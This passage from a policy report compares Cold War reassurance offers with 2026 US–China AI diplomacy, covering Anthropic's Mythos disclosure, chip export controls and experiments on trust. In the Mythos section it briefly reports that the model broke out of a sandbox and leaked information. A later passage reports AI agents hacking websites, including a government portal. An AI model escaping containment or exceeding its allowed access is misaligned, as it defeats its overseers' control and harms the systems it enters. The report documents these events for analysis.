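None of this reassured the US government. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. In April 2025 his administration began requiring licences to sell the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It dropped its objection to those sales in July. R1 probably strengthened the case for the April decision, but the United States had been restricting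 chip exports since October 2022. The July reversal suggests that commercial interests and trade talks mattered at least as much as R1.

R1 alarmed Americans because it showed that their lead was smaller than many had assumed. Releasing its weights for free did not ease that fear, because it let other countries use one model but gave no indication of what DeepSeek or the Chinese government would do with the next one.

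### What Anthropic revealed, and whom it let in

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, the company said that some of the model's cybersecurity skills came from general improvements, not deliberate training. Mythos had, on its own, found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, free software that many programs use to handle video. It had also broken out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it, and leaked information to the internet.

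The FFmpeg flaw showed that the model could help defenders, and Anthropic could describe it safely because a fix existed. The escape showed that Anthropic did not fully control the model. A company that wanted only to advertise would have had some reason to leave out the escape. However, Anthropic has long presented itself as candid about danger, and its critics regard such candour as a form of advertising.

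Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing, which gave a limited version of Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work. The named partners were the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for using the model. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

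Project Glasswing combined disclosure with restraint, but the restraint was not meant to reassure Beijing. By keeping Mythos off the open market, Anthropic gave up sales and made the model harder for criminals to use, which gave the public some reassurance. A Chinese official could see the same decision as the United States keeping a new means of attack for itself and strengthening its own defences first.

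The official also could not learn much about American intentions from it. A United States that planned to use Mythos against China would have been at least as eager as one that did not to keep it from China, and to protect American banks and software companies before anyone could retaliate. By Kydd and Yoder's standard, the restraint therefore did not distinguish a hostile sender from a benign one. The US government had also made no promise of its own with the announcement.

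### How people in China read it

The Chinese commentators whom ChinaTalk translated mostly believed what Anthropic said about Mythos, and few observers openly doubted it. Some Chinese users, though, call the company's model Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic supports export controls and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns about AI in the hands of dictatorships. Anthropic does not officially offer Claude in China, but programmers there use it widely and like it.

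Some approved of Anthropic's approach. In the technology outlet GeekPark, a pseudonymous writer defended the decision to publicise what Mythos could do while withholding general access. The writer argued that publicity would push people to improve their defences, whereas general access might set off a catastrophe. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet, X.PIN, that Mythos mattered more because it would let people with no training attempt serious attacks than because it gave hackers a stronger tool. He therefore thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

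Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, was more cynical. It imagined Anthropic warning that evil nations were six months to a year from having the same capability, then charging companies that shared its values for protection. It also rejected the comforting belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up. Smaller developers often improve their models by training them on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Founder Park reasoned that if American companies stopped selling their best models, their competitors could no longer train on those models' answers and would find it harder even to learn how they worked.

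China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were the most worried about security. Chinese energy, finance, health and government systems run a lot of open-source software, in which Mythos had already found many serious flaws. They argued that Glasswing's partners could learn of these flaws early and fix them, while Chinese companies would have to search for them unaided and would stay exposed for longer. They expected state-backed and criminal attacks on China to become harder to detect.

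IDC's complaint is too strong in one respect, because users in China can install published fixes to open-source software as easily as anyone else, and the Linux Foundation's place in Glasswing made such fixes more likely. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then target anyone who has not installed it. Partners who knew about the flaw beforehand could prepare. Chinese companies also run many programs that no Glasswing partner had any reason to examine.

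These speakers were journalists, commentators, consultants and one anonymous researcher. Their comments show how Mythos looked to well-informed people in the Chinese technology industry, who had commercial worries that officials may not share. The government's conclusions have to be inferred from what it said and did afterwards.

### Did the disclosure change Chinese policy?

Chinese leaders spoke more about the dangers of AI in the months after the announcement. In June Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would control risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation with others on AI oversight. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi praised openness but also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under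 human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes both men and treats their remarks as signs of real concern, though neither quoted passage mentions Mythos.

The most specific evidence is a Reuters report of 7 July, also relayed by ChinaTalk, that Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. They might also bar some models from public release or keep them for domestic use. Such limits would resemble what Anthropic had done with Mythos. But regulators often consider measures they never adopt, and China could want such a rule simply to keep valuable technology at home.

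Chinese companies kept publishing powerful models. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, both with open weights. ChinaTalk's analysts saw no sign that officials had examined either model closely before its release. These releases suggest that Mythos had not frightened Beijing into treating such models as weapons, though officials may have thought the models still fell well short of Mythos. Z.ai's co-founder, Jie Tang, said in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year.

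ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about what Beijing would do when that happened. Jordan Schneider, who runs the publication, put a 65 percent chance on a Chinese version of Glasswing, in which ministries and trusted companies get the model first. A colleague, Aqib, thought an open release was as likely as a Chinese Glasswing. Irene Zhang thought the most likely outcome, at 45 percent, was that the government would keep the model secret. They said they were guessing, and the range of their guesses suggests how little outsiders know.

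Zhang's reasons matter for any future attempt at openness. China kept its nuclear and missile programme secret for years, and she thinks a model would be easier to hide than the mines and factories that programme needed. Nobody outside China has a confident estimate of its computing power for AI. Satellites could count missile silos well enough for the 1972 agreement, but they cannot show which chips a data centre contains or how heavily it is used.

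After Mythos, Chinese officials talked more about preventing harm from AI and reportedly considered holding back their best models. Mythos may have been one reason, but other American models appeared in the same months and the leaders had discussed AI in May. None of these sources links new Chinese spending to the disclosure. China was already trying hard to catch up, so it would be difficult to tell whether Mythos accelerated the race.

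The effect on American policy was probably greater. ChinaTalk describes the result as an unofficial system in which companies need White House approval before releasing their most advanced models. An American company's disclosure had led the US government to take more control over the technology. Beijing could interpret that as responsible caution or as preparation to use the technology for the government's own purposes.

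### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

The two governments had one earlier agreement to build on. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been US policy since 2022, so Biden gave up nothing, and neither side offered a way to verify compliance. Still, each government could later quote the other's statement back to it. Officials had also held talks on AI in Geneva that May, but reached no agreement.

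Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. He and Xi discussed safeguards for AI but signed no new deals, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with Beijing on AI "because we are in the lead." He doubted that the talks would be the same if China were as far ahead, according to *China Economy* (2026).

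James Conant had made much the same argument about the bomb in 1946. It has some force, since a government that feels safe is freer to talk. But Bessent was also telling Beijing that Washington was willing to talk because China was weaker. Chinese leaders could infer that Washington would talk differently if it lost its lead, or that they would bargain better once they had caught up, and either inference would give them a reason to work faster.

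American officials made this worse over the summer. In June Bessent said the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In late July the administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security, according to Axios. Axios also reported that Xi had threatened to withhold minerals that the United States needs to make advanced computers and weapons.

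The first dialogue on AI nevertheless took place in September, as part of the eighth round of US–China trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement of 24 September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who were in charge of the trade talks, led the dialogue. This gave AI a place in the busiest channel between the two governments. It also made officials whose main business was tariffs responsible for the AI talks, and either side could now delay talks on safety over a dispute about soybeans or chips.

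Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry said the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI. The White House described the results similarly but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, which it said the leaders had agreed to use in place of "AI." Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

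Beijing did not quite confirm the change of name. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 26 September that China valued the American position and respected the American wording, and that the parties should go on seeking consensus (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). The difference may be harmless, but it could become awkward if an ordinary AI system caused an incident and one side argued that an agreement about superintelligence did not cover it.

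The need for a channel was clear by then. OpenAI had acknowledged that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

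A direct line, like the 1963 hotline, would let the responsible government explain quickly, but it would not make the explanation believable. A government that had ordered the attack could also call and say that an agent had escaped. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed anything, since a real attacker would be unlikely to give one. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, pointed out that the agreement's value depends on how it defines an incident and who answers the line on each side. The two governments had published neither detail.

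### Ten days in November

Bessent described the American offer most fully on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They were also setting up the direct channel for incidents. Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding.

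Sharing test methods resembles the Kennedy administration's hints about locks for nuclear weapons. Americans would be safer if Chinese companies found dangerous behaviour in their models before releasing them, whatever the Chinese government intended. The offer is therefore worth making even with little trust, but because it serves American interests, it is poor evidence of goodwill. Sharing some test methods is also risky, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid reveals something about how to attack one.

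Bessent himself limited the offer. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. It also reports that Trump, when he agreed to the incident channel in September, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

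Six days after the speech, two American measures against China became public. The State Department announced one of them, a declaration signed in San Francisco by the United States and nine partners to protect the AI supply chain. According to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026), the partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to protect goods, software and knowledge that would give a hostile power a real military or intelligence advantage. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed "small circles" around it.

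The other measure was a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), aimed at stopping Chinese companies from renting time on advanced AI chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. The United States already required licences to send such chips to China and about 40 other destinations, and to companies with Chinese owners anywhere in the world, but these requirements did not prevent renting. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains how the new rule tries to do this.

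- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.
- That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. Linked data centres count together.
- Five more countries need licences for all advanced chips. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, lists them as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS saw a higher risk of smuggling to China.
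- BIS will judge applications to supply the data centres case by case.

The threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train the most advanced models. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800 on the BIS scale, so simple addition puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the estimate is right and BIS refuses most applications, China will lose access to a large share of its AI computing power. If BIS approves many applications, the rule will mainly let Washington see who is renting which chips.

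Bessent led the dialogue on AI, and his Treasury Department directed and wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese officials therefore could not dismiss the rule as the work of a rival department that disliked the talks.

Domestic events partly explain the rule's timing. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia after revelations about his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that investigators suspected of helping divert Nvidia chips to China. Critics accused the Commerce Department of letting such smuggling continue. The administration needed to show that it was acting, and it might have issued the same rule that week even without Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi.

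Beijing objected to the rule without breaking off the talks. UDN's *美國擴大AI晶片管制* (2026) reports that Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials preparing the Shenzhen summit, was asked about the rule on 17 November and said that no single country or group should have AI to itself. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

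Trump and Xi met on 19 November alongside an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the day BIS had expected its rule to take effect. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, along with drug control and an action plan for stable relations. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times described the talks in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

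The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

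The first version would cover a drone that selects its own target, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave the machines to choose every target in it. The 2024 statement was much narrower than either, but it concerned a single decision and both governments put it in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from Shenzhen included the new understanding. The official news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That wording does not mention armed forces, and Xi had used much the same words in July.

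It is well established that the presidents discussed human control of AI, but only one American official, Bessent, has said that they reached a military agreement. Even if he described it exactly, neither side could easily tell whether the other was complying. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would then still be involved but would have little influence.

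Trump also reassured Xi in person, telling him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." That assurance did not cover their successors, and Trump had two years left in office. His party had just lost control of Congress, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the Democrats to press for stricter chip controls once the new members took their seats in January.

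His own position was also unclear. According to Mint, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated. At the summit, VOA reports, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may have meant that each country should make its own rules, but a Chinese negotiator would have struggled to tell what the United States would accept.

The two governments had confirmed that their next dialogue on AI would take place on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but the article does not establish whether the delegations met or settled anything. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

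### Whether the chip rules undo the offers

| | What it disclosed | What it offered | Conduct that cut against the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Examples of what Mythos could do | No general release; early access for chosen defenders | It chose no Chinese partners |
| US government | Claims to be ahead, with no figures | Regular talks, an incident channel, an exchange of test methods and, by Bessent's account, human control of military AI | The chip rule, the San Francisco declaration and planned bans on Chinese products |
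| Chinese government | Nothing specific about China's strongest models | The same talks and channel; support for openness and human control | Reported plans to restrict foreign access to its best models; threats over minerals and of countermeasures |

Some people who follow these talks see no contradiction between the American offers and the chip controls. BIS said its rule only stopped Chinese companies from evading existing restrictions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks with China, though he considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. He also called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

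Others expect rivalry to prevail over cooperation. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings but said it would not change America's decision to compete. An offensive realist would add that the United States was restraining China but not itself. It had offered talks, warnings and testing methods, all of which it could withdraw at will. None of these limited what American companies could build or how the American government could use it.

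The worked example from the start of the report helps to separate these arguments. In it, a rival that thinks a very strong state is as likely to be hostile as benign expects a harm of 45, and races because racing would do it a harm of only 30. Suppose, with invented figures again, that hostile and benign governments are equally likely to open a dialogue on AI, but that 90 percent of hostile ones and 60 percent of benign ones would tighten chip controls just before a summit. The dialogue would then leave the rival's estimate of the chance that the state is hostile at 0.5, while the controls would raise it to 0.6 and the expected harm to 54.

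But chip controls also make racing more expensive. If they double the cost to 60, the rival stays out of the race even though it trusts the stronger state less than before. This is the argument for staying ahead, and it does not depend on reassurance. It fails if the rival finds another source of chips. If the cost falls back to 30, the rival races and is also harder to reassure than before. A signal can then hold it back only if benign states are at least three times as likely as hostile ones to send it, up from twice.

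Much therefore depends on how quickly China can make its own chips. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls may remain effective for most of the period that worries both governments. But he also said that Chinese companies had ordered very few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply.

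## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten episodes from the preceding sections, including two Kennedy-era speeches that each conveyed little more than either strength or reassurance. An offer counts as costly here if a government with hostile aims would have minded making it, which is a matter of judgment.

| Case | What the maker revealed | What it offered | Cost to the maker | Equal burden? | Could the other side check? | The maker's other conduct | What followed |
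|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb and Baruch Plan, 1945–46 | That the bomb worked | To give up its bombs once control worked | High, but payable last | No, Moscow had to open up first | Yes, in the end | Went on making bombs | Soviet crash programme; first test in 1949 |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | The rough power of its weapons | Uranium for a shared agency | Low | No, it favoured Washington | The gifts, but not the arsenals | Relied more on nuclear weapons | An agency; the race went on |
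| Open Skies, 1955 | Nothing yet | To exchange blueprints and aerial photographs | Low | Equal duties, unequal loss | Yes | Was building the U-2 | Soviet refusal |
| Hot Springs speech, 1961 | Its lead in nuclear forces | One sentence of goodwill | None | – | No | Was adding missiles | Probably helped prompt the missiles in Cuba |
| American University speech, 1963 | Little new | A halt to atmospheric tests | Low at first | Roughly | Yes, from a distance | Was adding missiles | Test ban; Soviet build-up went on |
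| Shared missile defence, 1983–86 | A research programme | A future shield for both sides | None yet | No | Not for years | Restricted exports of technology | Disbelief and countermeasures |
| Gorbachev's cuts, 1988 | The forces it would cut, but not its spending | 500,000 troops and six tank divisions | High | No, it fell on Moscow | Yes, by satellite | Let allied governments fall in 1989 | Months of doubt, then agreed cuts |
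| Naval and army withdrawals, 1991 | Which weapons would go | Removal of many short-range nuclear weapons | Low | Roughly | No | Had just signed a treaty on long-range weapons | Soviet promises within eight days |
| Open Skies treaty, 1992 | Bases, to cameras with agreed limits | The same access for every member | Moderate | Roughly | Yes | Was cutting forces under other treaties | Over 1,500 flights; both powers later left |
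| US–China talks on AI, 2026 | A company's examples; official claims to lead | Talks, an incident channel and test methods | Low | The talks yes, the chip limits no | Hardly | Tightened chip controls | Talks went on; no known limit on either side's models |

How many of these cases succeeded depends on what counts as success. If success means that the rival gave something in return, the offers of 1963, 1991 and 1992 succeeded, and so did Gorbachev's cuts after a delay. If the rival also had to slow its arming, only the episodes at the end of the Cold War qualify, and the Soviet Union was already giving up the contest by then. None of the ten cases clearly shows a rival that was about to start a race holding back because of reassurance.

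### Cost to the sender

Signalling theory predicts that an offer will persuade a rival if the state making it gives up something significant, and will fail otherwise. Gorbachev's cuts fit this prediction best. The American offers of 1953, 1955 and the 1980s also fit, since they required Washington to give up little and none of them changed Moscow's view of American intentions much.

Kennedy's halt to testing and Bush's withdrawals do not fit the pattern. The halt interrupted no tests, and the weapons Bush withdrew had lost most of their use, yet Moscow answered both within days. The Baruch Plan is an exception of the opposite kind, because it failed even though it would eventually have ended the US nuclear monopoly. The Bikini tests were expensive, but a hostile government would not have minded that expense.

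A better predictor of whether an offer worked may be how much the receiver would lose by responding if the offer was insincere. Offers that required little sacrifice from the sender worked when they asked the receiver for something safe. The Soviet Union would have lost little by halting atmospheric tests or collecting short-range warheads, even if Washington had cheated. But if it had accepted Baruch's inspectors or Eisenhower's aircraft, the Americans would have kept whatever they learned.

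### Equal burden

Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan and the 1955 version of Open Skies, which would have placed a heavier burden on it than on the United States. It accepted the test ban and the 1992 treaty, whose burdens were closer to equal.

Gorbachev's cuts were the most unequal offer in the table, and they eventually persuaded because the burden fell on the Soviet Union, which was making the offer. Yoder argues that a hostile state would also sign a perfectly fair agreement, so only terms that favour the receiver reveal much about the offering state's intentions. A government may therefore have to choose between terms it can defend at home and terms that would convince other states.

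People also mean different things by fairness. In a 2014 national survey of Americans, Powers, Kertzer and two colleagues distinguished equality, where everyone gets the same, from equity, where shares depend on what each party contributes. People who cared most about equity were far more sensitive to whether other countries were contributing their share. Two governments could judge the same treaty by these different standards and sincerely disagree about whether it is fair.

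### Consistency with other conduct

Several offers failed while other actions by the same government contradicted them. Eisenhower offered uranium for peaceful use while his armed forces came to depend on nuclear weapons. Reagan promised to share the most advanced defences in the world while his officials restricted sales of ordinary industrial equipment.

However, Kennedy was also expanding his missile force in 1963, and he got a treaty. Most governments in the table were building weapons while they offered restraint, so a general build-up cannot explain why some offers worked and others did not. It seems to matter more whether a government's conduct contradicts the particular promise it is making. A new missile silo in 1963 gave Moscow almost no evidence about whether Kennedy would resume atmospheric tests, whereas a ban on selling machine tools was strong evidence about whether Americans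 would hand over lasers.

This fits Yoder's point that a rival must work out which of a state's aims an action concerns. He adds that states in a known dispute often reveal their priorities honestly, because they want concessions on what they value most. In the 1960s, Washington admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more believable. Gilpatric's speech at Hot Springs was partly this kind of bargaining, so it is a poor test of reassurance.

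By the same reasoning, the American chip rule of November 2026 does more damage to any American promise to share the benefits of AI than to the channel for reporting incidents. Beijing's decision to keep talking is consistent with this, but the rule was only days old when the presidents met.

### Crises and new leaders

The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the withdrawals of 1991 followed the attempted coup in Moscow. Both shocks gave the American and Soviet governments a shared danger. The Hot Springs speech came during the Berlin crisis, when neither side wanted to look weak. An offer may be more likely to succeed soon after a crisis than during one.

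Some psychological evidence supports this. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials of the Cold War and a case study of Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive judgment favours retaliation and showing resolve, while careful thought leads more often to diplomacy. An official with a week to consider a rival's offer may therefore read it more generously than one with an hour.

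A change of leader explains less. Gorbachev broke with his predecessors, but the arms race continued after Eisenhower's speech in December 1953, even though he was in his first year in office and Stalin had died nine months earlier. A new leader can also delay a response. George H. W. Bush took office weeks after Gorbachev announced his cuts and spent months reviewing policy before he responded.

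Advisers may matter as well as the leader. Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate how strongly each of 1,134 officials favoured the use of force. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. Bush's review fits this pattern, since the sceptical Scowcroft advised him throughout.

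### Ten famous cases

Each of these explanations fits some cases and fails in others. Ten cases are too few to distinguish between them, because four factors that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations. The cases are also not independent, since nine of them involve Washington and Moscow, and in each of these the leaders remembered the earlier ones. For example, Soviet officials judged Reagan's offer knowing what had happened to Baruch's.

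The most successful cases happened while the Soviet Union was declining, so it is hard to separate the effect of the decline from other causes. Yoder argues that states worry mainly about the intentions of rivals that are gaining power, because a declining rival will be less able to hurt them later. Western governments could therefore give Gorbachev the benefit of the doubt with less risk. His success is little evidence of whether a rival would trust a state whose power is rising.

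Historians also know about these episodes because something dramatic happened. If a government revealed a weapon and no one reacted, they would have little to write about, and the records of a private assurance that worked may still be in a closed archive. Successful offers are also more likely to come from leaders who already expected a good reception, as Kennedy could after Khrushchev agreed to test-ban talks. Historians may then credit the offer with creating a willingness to cooperate that already existed.

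Most of the races had begun before the disclosure. Soviet scientists were working on uranium before Hiroshima, and Chinese companies were trying to match American AI long before Anthropic announced Mythos. The cases are therefore better evidence about slowing a race than about preventing one. They also don't show what would have happened if the same government had made the same disclosure without the offer, or had kept silent. The closest comparison is between the Hot Springs and American University speeches, but the missile crisis came between them.

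### Experiments on reassurance

Experimenters can give one group a signal and withhold it from another, which historians cannot do. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the early laboratory work on Osgood's graduated steps in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978, and he and his colleagues ran further tests into the 1980s. Typically, students played repeated games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had planned. Players cooperated more when the opponent announced a friendly move and then made it, and repeated friendly moves built trust. The opponent's ability to retaliate protected it from exploitation.

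These results support Osgood's advice, but the scripted opponent was always following a conciliatory strategy when it said it was, so students were right to respond generously. A government has to consider that its rival may be making friendly moves to cheat later.

Yoder and Haynes's test of Kydd's model included that danger. Players knew only the chance that the other player was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to double them. After the first round, players guessed the other player's type and earned 50 cents if they were right. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

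The researchers chose odds and stakes to favour cooperation. Kydd's model predicted that pairs of benign players would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations. Their highest actual cooperation rate was just over 40 percent with all levels of trust combined, and 54 percent even when two players in three were benign.

Many players were too pessimistic. When a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43 percent defected. At the highest level of trust, with first-round stakes at 0.6 of the second round's, cooperating would have earned them an average of 91 cents, while defecting earned 65. The benign players who defected also learned less from a friendly move by the other player. Their trust in that player rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among those who had cooperated, and they guessed the player's type correctly 65 percent of the time,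 compared with 79 percent. Players' behaviour hardly changed with practice over a session.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people rather than something rivalry forces on everyone. Whether reassurance works may therefore depend a great deal on who receives it.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a real agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In two survey experiments, they tested how Americans with different outlooks interpreted costly signals of Iran's intentions. Those who had needed reassurance least changed their minds most. The signals therefore pushed opinion further apart, although in theory good evidence should persuade doubters. This is discouraging for anyone designing an offer, because the officials who most need persuading are likely to discount it.

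The reputation of the leader who makes the offer matters too. In April and May 2021, researchers asked American adults to imagine that Russia had closed some of its Arctic military bases in 2027, and asked whether the United States should close some of its own. The United States was the stronger power in the region in the version given to 2,186 respondents, while Russia was stronger in the version given to another 2,389. The researchers also varied how many bases Russia closed and whether its leader was known as a hawk or a dove.

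When the United States was stronger and Russia closed a single base, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if Russia's leader was a hawk, and 46 percent if the leader was a dove. Closing more bases raised overall support for reciprocating but did not significantly narrow this gap.

When the United States was weaker, Russia achieved almost nothing by closing one base. Only about 17 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate when a hawk made the gesture. Support was less than three points higher when a dove made it, although respondents were far more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. Support averaged 44 percent when Russia closed seven of its nine bases and gave up its local advantage. People in the weaker position evidently wanted to be safer, and a rival's sincerity alone did not make them safer. This matches the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan and Open Skies,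 and it is a problem for any leading power that hopes to calm a rival with small gestures.

### Chinese and American respondents

Few of these experiments included anyone from China. An exception is *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), in which Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran matching survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States. In both countries, they found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma, and it was especially strong among the Chinese respondents.

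They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to see the situation as the other side does. This changed the policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation. One plausible reason is that people who already think a rival is hostile will imagine hostile thoughts when they try to take its perspective.

Abbe (2026) warns American national security staff about the same problem. She considers perspective taking necessary, but finds that American observers tend to interpret others through their own way of thinking, while Chinese observers tend towards asymmetric and adversarial perceptions. An American official who designs an offer around what would reassure Washington may therefore choose something that Beijing interprets quite differently.

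### From students and voters to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that the students in their experiment probably reason less carefully about rivalry than officials do, so if even students respond to costly signals in the direction the theory predicts, officials probably will too. But officials might also cooperate more often than the students did, so the low rates of cooperation may not carry over to them. Yoder and Haynes cite an earlier experiment in which undergraduates and military officers differed significantly in how they gathered information and made choices.

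Other evidence suggests that political elites and the public differ less than critics assume. Kertzer (2022) analysed 162 paired treatments, in which researchers had run the same experiment on both groups, and found that political scientists overstate the difference between them. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested costly signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs changed the legislators' assessments, as they did the public's. How far legislators believed the signals varied with their general views on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience.

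The Knesset experiment was about resolve, however, and *Quick on the Draw* observes that researchers have mostly tested how people interpret hostile signals and have seldom tested reassurance. If goodwill is harder to prove than resolve, as Yoder argues, studies of threats will make reassurance look easier than it is.

Governments also decide in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which small groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found experimentally that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less in response to new information. If the same holds for reassurance, a committee that has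 already decided what a disclosure means will be hard to persuade with a later offer.

People making real decisions also have much more information than an experiment provides. Brutger, Kertzer and three colleagues (2023) repeated several well-known survey experiments with different amounts of background and found that extra detail weakened the effects. A Chinese or American official judging an offer about AI would weigh intelligence reports and years of grievances, so any single gesture may well have less effect than it did in the laboratory.

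## What either side could offer with an AI disclosure, and whether it would be believed

The talks and the incident channel that Washington agreed to in 2026 put no limit on how the United States could use its AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for offers that would, asking how the United States could convince a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival even if AI made it easy to do so. They call this restraint. It concerns how a country uses its lead, so it does not require slowing down or letting others catch up.

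They worry most that a frightened rival would attack before the American lead became overwhelming. They add that fear could push a rival to develop AI recklessly to keep pace.

### Decisive strategic advantage

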